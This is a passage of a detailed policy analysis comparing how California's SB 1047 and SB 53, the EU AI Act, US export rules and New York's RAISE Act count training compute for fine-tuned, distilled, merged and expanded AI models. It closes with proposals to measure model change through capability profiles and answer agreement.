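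The committee itself doubted that the new threshold would work, because the original developer would have to ensure that the model stayed safe through fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the original compute. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, starts to change a model's behaviour. Three-tenths of 13 trillion tokens is about 20 million times as much text as those 200,000 tokens.

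This comparison makes the threshold look somewhat worse than it is, because a change in behaviour can be as minor as a new writing style. A small amount of fine-tuning can teach a model to stop refusing requests much more easily than it can teach the model biology. The committee's remedy was still sensible. It would have let a state agency change the threshold from 2027 if evidence showed how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe.

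### The $10 million floor

The amendments of August 2024 made that remedy much weaker by adding the $10 million floor, which no agency could change. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presents the floor as protection for the open-source community. Calvin, who wrote it, was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The floor did protect small modifiers, since anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning did not count as a developer. But it did not help companies that published weights. According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* and the committee's account of the line, the original developer stayed responsible for everything below it. At $70 million per 10^26 FLOP, the floor would have prevented the state from moving the effective line below about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

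Because SB 1047 set cost floors of $100 million for training and $10 million for fine-tuning, cheaper computing would have lowered the fine-tuning threshold as a share of the smallest new covered model's training compute. When 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million, fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 FLOP cost $30 million, so only the number of operations mattered and the share was 30 per cent. If the price fell to a third of that, $100 million would buy 3 × 10^26 FLOP and $10 million would buy 3 × 10^25, so the share would be 10 per cent. At still lower prices, both thresholds would rise together and the share would stay at 10 per cent.

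### Fine-tuning by several companies

Under another August amendment, one person had to do all 3 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning for the threshold to be met. Calvin explains that an open model may have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning before its release, and that someone who modifies it later should not become responsible because of that earlier work. Calvin relies on common-law rules to stop people from coordinating runs to evade the threshold. The bill addressed this more directly by defining "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so two companies that deliberately shared one fine-tuning job would have counted as one person.

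The case is harder when companies don't coordinate. Suppose one company fine-tunes a covered model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the result, and an unrelated company later fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25. On a literal reading, the total of 4 × 10^25 FLOP is too much for the copy to be a derivative, so it must be a covered model, yet neither company did enough fine-tuning to be its developer. The original laboratory would no longer be responsible for the model, and neither would anyone else. SB 53 leaves a similar gap on its narrow reading.

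A court could have avoided this by counting each person's fine-tuning separately when deciding whether a copy was still a derivative. The laboratory would then have remained responsible however long the chain became. If ten such companies had added a total of 2 × 10^26 FLOP of training to a base model of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the laboratory would have been responsible for a model for which it had supplied 43 per cent of the compute.

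### Two cases that the EU would decide differently

SB 1047's fixed line and the EU's one-third test can point in opposite directions.

| Rule | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP added to 2 × 10^26 | 10^25 FLOP added to 2 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the base model's compute | 17.5% | 50% |
| EU one-third test | Modifier isn't a provider | Modifier is a provider, with systemic-risk duties |
| SB 1047, 5 June draft | Original developer responsible | No duties for anyone |
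| SB 1047, final text | Modifier responsible | No duties for anyone |

In the larger case, the modifier uses only about half of the European Commission's limit of 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP. But it exceeds California's fixed threshold, and at 2024 prices it would have spent well over $10 million. The June draft would have left responsibility with the original developer, because 17.5 per cent is below that draft's threshold of a quarter.

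In the smaller case, the modifier adds half as much compute as the original developer used. The base model is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the modifier takes on the full duties. SB 1047 would not have applied, because its fine-tuning rule required a covered base model and this one used only a fifth of the compute needed to be covered.

SB 1047's threshold for modifiers was lower than the EU's for any base model the bill covered, provided that 3 × 10^25 FLOP of training cost more than $10 million. The EU's threshold is a third of the base model's training compute, which is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP for the smallest covered model and rises with the size of the base model. A company modifying a model trained with 10^27 FLOP would have become responsible in California after adding 3 per cent more compute, compared with 33 per cent in the EU. The lower fixed threshold is a strength because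 3 × 10^25 FLOP is a great deal of training regardless of the base model's size. However, a modifier's duties would have depended on whether someone else's base model was covered.

This weakness is clearest when the base model used just under 10^26 FLOP. If a company adds 9 × 10^25 FLOP of training to another developer's model that was also trained with 9 × 10^25, the total is 1.8 × 10^26, but the base model was not covered and neither company used more than 10^26 on its own. The result would have been a covered model only if "trained using" included both companies' work, and the bill did not specify whether it did.

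### The dispute over open weights

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, argued that developers could be liable for uses they could not control, and that this would discourage them from publishing weights. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the Chamber's view that "liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm". Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* predicted that large open models would be hard to develop or use in California, because the bill required developers to prevent downstream modifications.

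The fear that developers would have to shut down strangers' copies was the easiest to answer, because after the June amendments the shutdown duty applied only to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. Context Fund's objection was also too broad. The final text required reasonable protections against *unsafe* modifications, and it required them for derivatives only if the developer controlled those derivatives.

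The main disagreement was over the duty to consider harm from other people's derivatives. Supporters replied that the duty required reasonable care, not a guarantee. Until August the bill had required "reasonable assurance", but the final version used the ordinary standard of negligence law, which is the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. It listed four factors for courts to consider, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol and how it compared with those of similar developers. Techdirt's *SB 1047* objects that reasonable care is so vague that developers could face endless litigation over whether they had done enough. The criticism is fair, but American companies already face this standard for most of what they do, and only the attorney general could sue to enforce the safety duties.

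The August amendments also tightened the required link between a model and a harm, so that the developer's own conduct, such as creating or releasing the model, had to cause or materially enable the harm. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says that judges often ask whether the culprit could have caused the harm anyway. The developer of an open model isn't liable if a terrorist group fine-tunes it to plan an attack but could have done as well with a textbook. If the model supplied the missing expertise, the developer has to show that it took reasonable care before releasing it.

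Critics were right that a developer cannot supervise copies once it has published the weights, but it decides whether to publish them, and it can first hire experts to fine-tune the model for harmful purposes and see what happens. thezvi argues that if any fine-tuning ended the original developer's responsibility, there would in effect be no rules for open models, because users can remove their safeguards so easily. This argument is persuasive for cheap and predictable modifications but much weaker for one costing $20 million, which could teach the model things that its developer had no reason to test for. A negligence standard allows for that difference, since a developer is less likely to be at fault for something it could not foresee.

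In practice, the bill still burdened developers of open-weight models more than developers of closed ones. If tests showed that a few thousand dollars of fine-tuning could make a model help with a biological weapon, the developer of a closed model could restrict access to fine-tuning and monitor its users. The developer of an open model might have had no adequate safeguard except withholding the weights. Supporters could argue that this difference was justified.

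SB 1047 would also have voided any contract term that shifted liability under the bill to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products, so an original developer could not have used a licence to pass its liability on to modifiers. In the EU, by contrast, Orrick recommends that providers use compensation clauses.

### What the veto said about thresholds

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the threshold itself and did not mention derivatives or fine-tuning. In his view, the central question was whether to regulate models by their cost and the number of computations used to develop them, or by their actual risks. He warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system operated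 in high-risk settings or used sensitive data.

Among modified models, Newsom's warning about specialised models was right only for those built on bases too small for the bill to cover. If a company had fine-tuned a covered model for chemistry, the bill would have covered the result through the original developer, however small the modification (leaving aside the apparent drafting mistake). If the company had started from a model of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the bill would have had no effect.

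Newsom's alternative, regulating how AI systems are used, is harder to apply to modified models. thezvi argues in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that rules on the use of a dangerous system come too late, because nobody can enforce them on its users. This is a serious objection for open-weight models, since the original developer usually does not know who is using them.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, did not resolve his complaint, because it also leaves out smaller specialised models. It replaced the derivative category with a running total of training compute, and its sponsors narrowed it further to meet opposition. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, one of these changes excluded foundation models below the compute threshold.

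### Federal rules: export controls and voluntary reviews

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued an export rule that required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. According to Perkins Coie, it applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and left open weights uncontrolled. Because a company could otherwise avoid the rule by improving an open model and keeping the result private, the rule also controlled such models if the added training was large enough. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* gives the threshold as 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the compute used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher.

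The percentage thus referred to the best open model in the world, not the one the company had modified. If that model had been trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit would have been 5 × 10^25, and a company adding 3.5 × 10^25 would have stayed below it despite crossing SB 1047's line. This reference point suited the rule's purpose of keeping foreign rivals from getting something much better than what anyone could already download. It would suit a safety law less well, because publishing a stronger open model does not make somebody else's modification safer. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) lists the rule as defunct.

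The White House finalised a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models in August 2026 but does not plan to publish it. According to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, a leaked detail indicates that the framework leaves out open-weight models. That detail does not tell a company whether the review covers a closed model built from an open one. The export rule had addressed that case with a number.

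## Compute inherited from other models: distillation, merging and expansion

SB 1047's provisions on derivative models and the EU's one-third test both apply to developers who start from a copy of someone else's weights. But a developer can also build on earlier training without copying any weights, by training a new model on an existing model's outputs. Or it can combine, shrink or enlarge existing weights into a model with a different size and structure from the original. In each case, a counting rule must specify how much of the earlier compute counts toward the new model.

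### How earlier training carries over

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. The developer can train the student on text the teacher generates, just as on any other text. Alternatively, the student can learn to match the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token, as in the experiments in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). These probabilities give the student more information per token than ordinary text does, because they also show which other tokens were plausible. The student's weights can start out random, so none need to come from the teacher.

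The other techniques reuse weights directly. To merge two models with the same structure, usually fine-tuned from one base model, a developer averages each pair of corresponding weights. In weight averaging, the models are often copies saved at different points in a single training run. Initialising means starting a new run from existing weights instead of random ones. A developer may first prune a large model, removing the parts that contribute least, and then train what remains. In model expansion, the developer copies or adds layers to make a small model larger, then continues training.

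| Technique | What the new model takes from the old one | Does the old model's training count in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Text or probabilities | No, but generating private training data does |
| Merging and averaging | Weights from several models or saved copies | Yes |
| Initialising, with or without pruning | Some or all of the weights | Yes |
| Expansion | The weights of a smaller model | Yes |

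The European Commission doesn't mention expansion by name, but its rule on integrating existing weights covers it.

### One student, two totals

Suppose a provider has a teacher with 400 billion active parameters, trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The teacher generates 2 trillion tokens of text, which the provider keeps private. Generation takes two operations per active parameter per token:

2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

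The provider then trains a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the teacher's text:

6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The student's cumulative count is 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If the provider had instead pruned the teacher to 30 billion parameters and trained the resulting model on the same data, the count would include the teacher's training compute and come to 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about 16 times as high, although the two models would be the same size and might have similar abilities.

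The pruned student keeps only 7.5 per cent of the teacher's parameters, but the Commission's wording doesn't suggest that it inherits only that share of the teacher's compute. The surviving weights got their values in a run that trained all the parameters together, so no separate 7.5 per cent of the compute produced them. A provider might still argue for a proportional count, which would bring the total to about 7.2 × 10^24, below the threshold.

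The total also depends on how the provider distils. If the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, the teacher has to process all 10 trillion tokens, which takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines have no specific rule for this compute. They exclude only the compute used to train the teacher, so running the teacher probably counts under the general rule that includes all compute contributing to capabilities. The student's total would then be 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just short of the threshold.

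The practical reasons to exclude the teacher's training compute are that a developer may not know how much went into another company's model, and that one teacher may train dozens of students. Neither reason is very convincing when a provider distils its own model, because it has the records and could count the teacher's compute toward each student's total without adding those totals together.

### Is a provider's own student a new model?

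The exclusion would matter less if the EU's lifecycle rule, which mentions distillation, made the student a later version of its teacher. The student in the example would then be part of a model already far above 10^25 FLOP, and the provider's duty to assess systemic risk would extend to it.

However, a model's lifecycle begins with a large pre-training run, which the European Commission describes as the foundational run that builds the model's general capabilities. A student that starts from random weights and trains on 10 trillion tokens has had its own foundational run, so it seems more natural to treat it as a new model with a count of 3.4 × 10^24. A pruned teacher that needs only a little further training remains the same model because it has not had a second foundational run.

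The annex excludes the training of a distillation parent "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". This phrase makes most sense as a rule against double counting, so that a provider that uses an earlier version of a model as the teacher for a later one doesn't have to add the earlier training a second time. Taken literally, it would also let a provider remove a model's pre-training from the count by using the model to teach itself. The Commission can hardly have intended that, since it also requires providers to include all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates.

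The question matters commercially because companies often sell a large model alongside smaller, cheaper ones. If each small model has its own lifecycle, a provider has to assess the systemic risk of its largest model but perhaps not of the student that most customers use. The Commission could still classify the student as a model with systemic risk based on its capabilities.

### A teacher that nobody releases

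Pistillo and Villalobos describe a more deliberate way to use distillation. A developer trains a teacher model above the threshold, keeps it off the market, and sells only a student model that stays below the threshold. They call the teacher "incognito" and point out that the plan's success depends on whether regulators check models that companies use only internally.

In the EU, an unreleased teacher may count as being on the market. The European Commission's examples of models on the market include one that a company runs only internally but needs in order to supply its customers. A teacher that regularly produces training data for a company's products could fit that description. The company could argue that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and that teaching a student is development. This argument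 is stronger for a teacher used once than for one that supports a series of products.

California's SB 53 applies to a teacher model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP even if the company never releases it, so a large developer has to include the teacher in its regular reports on risks from internal use. But the student may be far below the threshold, in which case the developer can release it without a transparency report and the state could learn nothing about it.

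### Merging at almost no cost

Averaging two models with 100 billion parameters each takes only a few hundred billion operations, far less than training either one. The European Commission therefore counts the compute used to train the original models, to which the merge adds very little.

Suppose a developer publishes a base model trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP. One company fine-tunes it for programming and another for medicine, each using 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and both publish their versions. A third company merges them. Adding up each version's full history would give 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which counts the base model's training twice. The guidelines don't address shared histories, but the base model was trained only once, so a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP makes more sense, and this is still above the threshold.

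The third company, however, used almost no compute itself. The one-third test covers the compute used for the modification, so the company isn't a provider if only the averaging counts. Even if the medical training counts as part of its change to the programming version, the modification adds only 22 per cent. The company would exceed one third only if it had to count the medical version's entire training history as part of the modification. The annex gives the merged model a total above 10^25 FLOP, but the one-third test may leave nobody responsible for it. The Commission could avoid this by applying the test to all the compute that a merge brings in from outside the starting model, counting shared training once, and by setting a limit lower than a third for merges that pass 10^25 FLOP.

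A model can also combine merging and distillation. InfiX AI developed *InfiX-V1* (2026) partly by training specialist versions for separate domains with reinforcement learning, then merging weights and distilling from several teachers. Under the EU's annex, the compute used to train a specialist counts if the developer merges its weights into the final model, but the exclusion for distillation may apply if the specialist serves only as a teacher. This gives developers close to a threshold a reason to prefer distillation even where merging works equally well.

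### Growing a small model into a large one

Expansion saves compute because a small model takes less compute to train on each token. *InfiX-V1* describes a method called stacking, in which the developer duplicates the whole model, removes some layers from the end of the original and the start of the copy, and places the copy on top. Removing four layers from each turns a 24-layer model into a 40-layer one. Developers can also widen a mixture-of-experts model by duplicating its most-used experts and adding slight random changes so that the copies develop differently.

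The provider has to calculate each stage separately. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the provider then expands it to 100 billion parameters and trains it on another 10 trillion tokens, that adds 6 × 10^24, for a total of 9 × 10^24. Multiplying the final size by all 20 trillion tokens would give 1.2 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model over the EU's threshold.

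The sum of the two stages leaves out nothing, but it may understate the model's ability compared with a model trained at full size from the start. InfiX AI compared the two approaches in smaller experiments, counting the compute used before the expansion. It fitted the model's loss, or prediction error, to compute (*C*) and found a loss of 2.426 × C^(−0.0597) for training from scratch and 2.394 × C^(−0.0597) with one depth expansion. The expanded model therefore needs this share of the compute to reach the same loss:

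(2.394 / 2.426)^(1/0.0597) ≈ 0.80

If this 20 per cent saving also holds for larger models, the expanded model in the example performs about as well as one trained from scratch with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the thresholds for expanded models to correct for such savings, which they put at 20 to 76 per cent. The EU's threshold would fall to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or to 2 × 10^24 on a cautious approach. The American threshold would fall from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25, or to 2 × 10^25 on the cautious approach. A 20 per cent saving would justify lowering the EU's threshold only to 8 × 10^24.

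Their range comes from experiments published from 2022 to 2024, mostly on small models. The highest saving, 76 per cent, is for DeiT-B, an image classifier. The same method saved 39 per cent on BERT-Base, a language model from 2018, and 60 per cent on a small GPT model. Another method saved 45 per cent on BERT-Base but only 23 per cent on GPT-2 Medium. The 76 per cent figure is therefore a poor basis for a rule about large language models.

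Newer results vary just as widely. *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025) starts with a model of at most one layer, increases its depth up to sixtyfold, and reports reducing computation to 20 per cent. In its full runs, only the last fifth of the training steps take place at full size. Developers of production models have been more cautious. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), the Chinese company Meituan built its large model LongCat-Flash by first training a half-scale model on tens of billions of tokens and then stacking its layers. Large models usually train on trillions of tokens, so the EU's rule on reused weights adds very little to the total here.

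Savings range from 20 to 80 per cent, so a single correction factor would be mostly guesswork. It would also correct for only one of many ways to get more from the same compute. InfiX AI estimates that its model delivers about eight times as much "intelligence per compute" as the best competitor, and attributes this to better-chosen data and a faster training system as well as expansion. A lower threshold for all models, reviewed as methods improve, would account for these gains more consistently.

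### How much compute distillation saves

Pistillo and Villalobos make two proposals for distillation and related techniques. The first would cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, whatever the student's own compute and whether or not the teacher is on the market. The second would lower the threshold for students in proportion to the compute they save, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate at up to about tenfold. A tenfold reduction would put the threshold at 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. The student in the earlier example, at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, would then be covered in the EU under either proposal.

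The tenfold figure combines results that measure different things:

| Experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| TinyBERT | Student 7.5 times smaller than its teacher |
| DistilBERT | Student 40% smaller than its teacher |
| Orca, taught by ChatGPT and GPT-4 | About 10 times less compute than ChatGPT |
| MiniLLM | Same performance as undistilled models with up to 60% less compute |
| Kickstarting | Same performance in 9.6 times fewer steps |
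| Reincarnation | 10 to 15 times less compute to match an earlier model, 2 to 5 times less to surpass it |

Kickstarting and reincarnation are reinforcement learning techniques. In kickstarting, trained models demonstrate a task to a new model, which can outperform them. Reincarnation uses earlier models to speed up a new model's training.

A smaller student isn't evidence of an equal saving in compute. Measuring the saving requires knowing how much compute an equally good model would need *without* a teacher, and some students are weaker than their teachers. Among the language models in the table, the MiniLLM comparison comes closest to measuring this. A saving of 60 per cent is a factor of 2.5, which would lower the EU's adjusted threshold to 4 × 10^24. The student in the example would fall below that threshold.

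Busbridge and colleagues studied the question more systematically, with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion training tokens. They split the compute of distillation into three parts:

total ≈ student training + running the teacher + training the teacher

When the teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which increases with the student's size. Beyond that, ordinary training is at least as good. A better teacher doesn't always help, because a student can have trouble imitating a much more capable teacher. When total compute includes the teacher's training, distilling a single student always produces a worse model than ordinary training with the same compute.

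Distillation therefore moves some of the computation behind a student into the teacher, where the EU doesn't count it, rather than making it unnecessary. The reduction in counted compute can be modest for a single student. For students above roughly 10 billion parameters and a total budget of 10^25 FLOP or more, Busbridge and colleagues find that dividing the budget about equally among the three parts works best. A provider with a budget of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would then report about 8 × 10^24, and would have a worse model than if it had used the whole budget for ordinary training. The reduction becomes large when a company already has a powerful teacher or uses it for many students, as the biggest laboratories can.

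These experiments measured how well models predict English web text, not how well they write code or solve problems after reinforcement learning, so they don't rule out larger savings on particular tasks. They do show that the saving depends on the student's size, the budget and the teacher. A fixed tenfold adjustment would therefore be too strict for many students and could be too lenient for others. It would also need a rule for how much of a teacher's output makes a model "distilled". Without one, training on a few thousand generated answers would lower a model's threshold tenfold.

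The first proposal avoids estimating the savings, but it needs a minimum size. Without one, a student who trained a hobby model on a few thousand answers from a frontier model would have the same duties as a frontier laboratory.

### New York's clause on distilled models

New York's legislature passed a version of this proposal in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also included models produced by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. At the 2024 price of about $70 million per 10^26 FLOP, $5 million bought roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP, a fourteenth of the 10^26 threshold.

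An earlier print of the bill in the New York State Senate had no minimum cost for distilled models. The final version added one and narrowed "compute cost" from all the compute used in training to the "final training run". The cost of generating the teacher's text therefore didn't count, and a developer that trained its student in two runs could have left out the cost of the first. The student in the earlier example would have cost about $1.3 million to train, so the act would not have covered it even if its teacher had been much larger.

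The definition of distillation had gaps too. The student had to be smaller than the teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities", but the bill set no test for similarity. The technique had to be a form of supervised learning, which might leave out some uses of a teacher in reinforcement learning. The teacher also had to pass the main threshold, so a model distilled from a student was not covered.

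The duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. A start-up with a single $10 million student would have had no duties, while a laboratory already over the $100 million threshold would have needed a safety protocol for the same student. The clause therefore mainly covered laboratories' own smaller models. This made it more workable than a rule for every student, because a developer knows the teacher's compute when it trained the teacher itself.

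The New York State Senate's text also dealt with unreleased teacher models better than the later law does. It counted a developer's own use of a frontier model as deployment, except for training or developing "the frontier model". Using a teacher to train a different model did not clearly fall within that exception, so the developer might have needed a safety protocol for the teacher before distilling it.

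Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after agreeing on changes with its sponsors, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, so the distillation clause may have been in force for about a week.

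The amendments dropped it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the original article and replaces it with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new definition of a frontier model uses the same running total as SB 53, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the compute and annual revenue thresholds also match.

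New York's and California's laws therefore now have the same gap. The teacher's training doesn't count if a developer trains a student from random weights, because the developer isn't modifying a "preceding foundation model", but it probably does count if the developer prunes the teacher and trains it further. From 2028, the office that oversees New York's law must publish a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes such as restoring a clause for developers' own students.

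### What a developer can know about someone else's teacher

Companies also distil models they don't own. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly accused Chinese developers of collecting answers from their closed models on a large scale to train competing ones. A company that does this has no access to the teacher's weights, so it sends questions through an interface and stores the answers.

Such a company can become a provider in the EU without meeting the one-third test. If it trains its student from random weights, the student is its own model, and the ordinary threshold of 10^23 FLOP applies. If it fine-tunes an existing base model on the teacher's answers, it is a downstream modifier of that base model, not of the teacher.

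The company would have to include the compute used to generate the private answers in the student's cumulative count. It knows roughly how many tokens it received but usually not how many active parameters the teacher has. For 100 billion tokens, the compute would be 10^22 FLOP if the teacher has 50 billion active parameters and 2 × 10^23 if it has a trillion. Even the higher figure is only 2 per cent of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The uncertainty would matter for trillions of tokens, which few outsiders can afford. At $10 per million tokens, the 2 trillion tokens in the earlier example would cost $20 million.

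A rule based on the teacher's training would be much harder to follow for a company that didn't train the teacher. Under Pistillo and Villalobos's first proposal, the company would have to know whether the teacher is above the threshold. In the EU, it might find out from the list of models with systemic risk that the AI Act requires the Commission to publish. New York's original clause would have required it to know whether the teacher had used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A teacher's reputation is a poor guide to its training compute, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP.

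The teacher model's provider knows the model's size and training compute. It can also see how many tokens each account receives, although a customer can hide its total by using many accounts. But the provider doesn't know which answers end up in a training set or how large the student model is. A regulator that wanted to count the teacher's contribution would therefore need records from both companies, and a student's developer that collected the answers secretly has a strong reason to withhold its records.

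## Measuring whether a modified model behaves like a new one

Counting rules use compute as a stand-in for how much a model has changed. A regulator could instead test the model before and after a modification and compare the results. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging the change either by testing both models or by estimating it from facts about the modification, such as its compute. The researchers wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. The Commission released it in October 2025, three months after publishing the one-third test, but it does not represent the Commission's position.

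The AI Act is little help in deciding when a modified model counts as new, partly because it doesn't clearly define an AI model, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out. Pacchiardi and colleagues think there is no objectively correct point at which a changed model becomes a different one, but they consider its behaviour relevant. Moving a model to new chips can't make it a new model, because its answers stay the same. They also don't count better prompts or access to tools, which leave the model itself unchanged. Fine-tuning, pruning, removing knowledge and storing the weights at lower numerical precision (quantisation) can all change how a model behaves.

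### Comparing capability profiles

A capability profile is a short list of numbers showing how demanding a task a model can handle in each of several broad areas. Pacchiardi and colleagues take their four areas from a companion study, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which narrowed down a list of 14 abilities to limit the work for developers. Testers rate how much of each ability a question demands, then estimate the model's level from how its success rate changes as the demands rise.

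After testing the original and the modified model, the regulator calculates the distance between the two profiles. It can add up the changes in all four areas, ignoring whether they are gains or losses (the L1 distance), or take only the largest change (the L∞ distance). The levels in this example are invented:

| Area | Original | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
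| Comprehension and expression | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Learning and abstraction | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Sum of changes (L1) | | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Largest change (L∞) | | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Versions A and B have equal L1 distances, although A is slightly better at everything and B is much better at reasoning. Pacchiardi and colleagues still prefer L1 because it covers every area and adds up over successive modifications in the same direction. If three companies in a chain each raise a model's reasoning level by 0.4, the distances add up to 1.2. This helps only if the regulator compares the last version with the original model. If each company compares its version with the one it received, a long chain of modifications can avoid triggering this test, just as it can with the one-third test.

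Four broad areas can also miss a narrow but important change. A company could teach a model a lot of specialised chemistry without much change in its general reasoning level. A capability profile does not show what a model *tends* to do, either. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a model whose rate of urgent-care recommendations fell from 29.0 to 10.8 per cent after fine-tuning. That drop could endanger patients even if the model's abilities had not changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of such tendencies but leave the details to future work.

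### Comparing individual answers

Two models with the same average score can get different questions right. To detect this, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a measure called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It uses multiple-choice questions and the probability that each model assigns to every option:

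CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs = average over all questions of [sum over the options of p₁ × p₂]

c_exp = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × average of 1 / (n − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models assign to the same option, a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities they assign to the correct option, and n is the number of options in a question. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that the models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement, c_exp, is the agreement that two unrelated models with these accuracies would reach by chance. CAPA is 0 if the observed agreement equals the expected agreement, negative if it is lower, and 1 if both models are always certain of the same answer.

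If the probabilities are unavailable, testers can assign 1 to the option a model chose and 0 to the rest. Suppose a base model and its modified version each answer ten questions with four options:

| Questions | Base model | Modified model | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Right | Right | Yes |
| 5 and 6 | Right | Wrong | No |
| 7 and 8 | Wrong | Right | No |
| 9 | Wrong, chose B | Wrong, chose B | Yes |
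| 10 | Wrong, chose B | Wrong, chose C | No |

Both models score 60 per cent, so a comparison of averages shows no change. But they give the same answer to only five questions:

c_obs = 5 / 10 = 0.5

c_exp = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 1/3 ≈ 0.413

CAPA = (0.5 − 0.413) / (1 − 0.413) ≈ 0.15

The modified model is only slightly more like its base than an unrelated model with the same score would be. A real test would need far more than ten questions, because with so few, a single different answer changes the result a lot.

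Pacchiardi and colleagues would treat a model as distinct if its CAPA fell below a fixed threshold. This test is flawed when testers use the full probabilities, because identical models can score low if they are unsure. For example, a model might assign 70 per cent to the right answer and 10 per cent to each of three wrong ones on every question. Its observed agreement with an exact copy of itself is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. The expected agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² / 3, which is also 0.52, so CAPA is 0. A regulator could avoid this by comparing the base model with itself and measuring how far the modified model's CAPA with the base model falls below that score.

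Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles to CAPA for general-purpose models. CAPA depends heavily on the choice of questions, and covering everything such a model can do would take an impractical number of them. But a regulator that mainly cares about one subject, such as biology, can make use of this sensitivity by choosing questions on that subject alone.

### Estimating the change without testing

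Testing every modified model would be a moderate burden, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies, which are easier to record:

- the cost of the modification
- its compute
- the amount and variety of its data
- its strength, such as how many weights it changed or how much of the model it pruned

Any of these can be absolute or relative to the base model. The one-third test uses one such proxy, relative compute.

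The same amount of compute can have different effects depending on the method. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so it takes less compute than updating the whole model. Pacchiardi and colleagues also stress that adding a skill is much harder than removing one. For quantisation, they don't consider compute a usable proxy.

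They therefore propose testing the proxies separately for each common method:

1. Choose the proxies that describe the method.
2. Design experiments that vary them systematically.
3. Apply the experiments to several models.
4. Measure how far each model's capability profile moves.
5. If the proxies predict the movement well enough, set a limit on them that matches the chosen limit for the profile.

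For quantisation, testers could reduce several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and measure how much each model's profile changes. If the change was always small at 6 bits and large at 4, the regulator could set the threshold between 6 and 4 bits without testing every later model.

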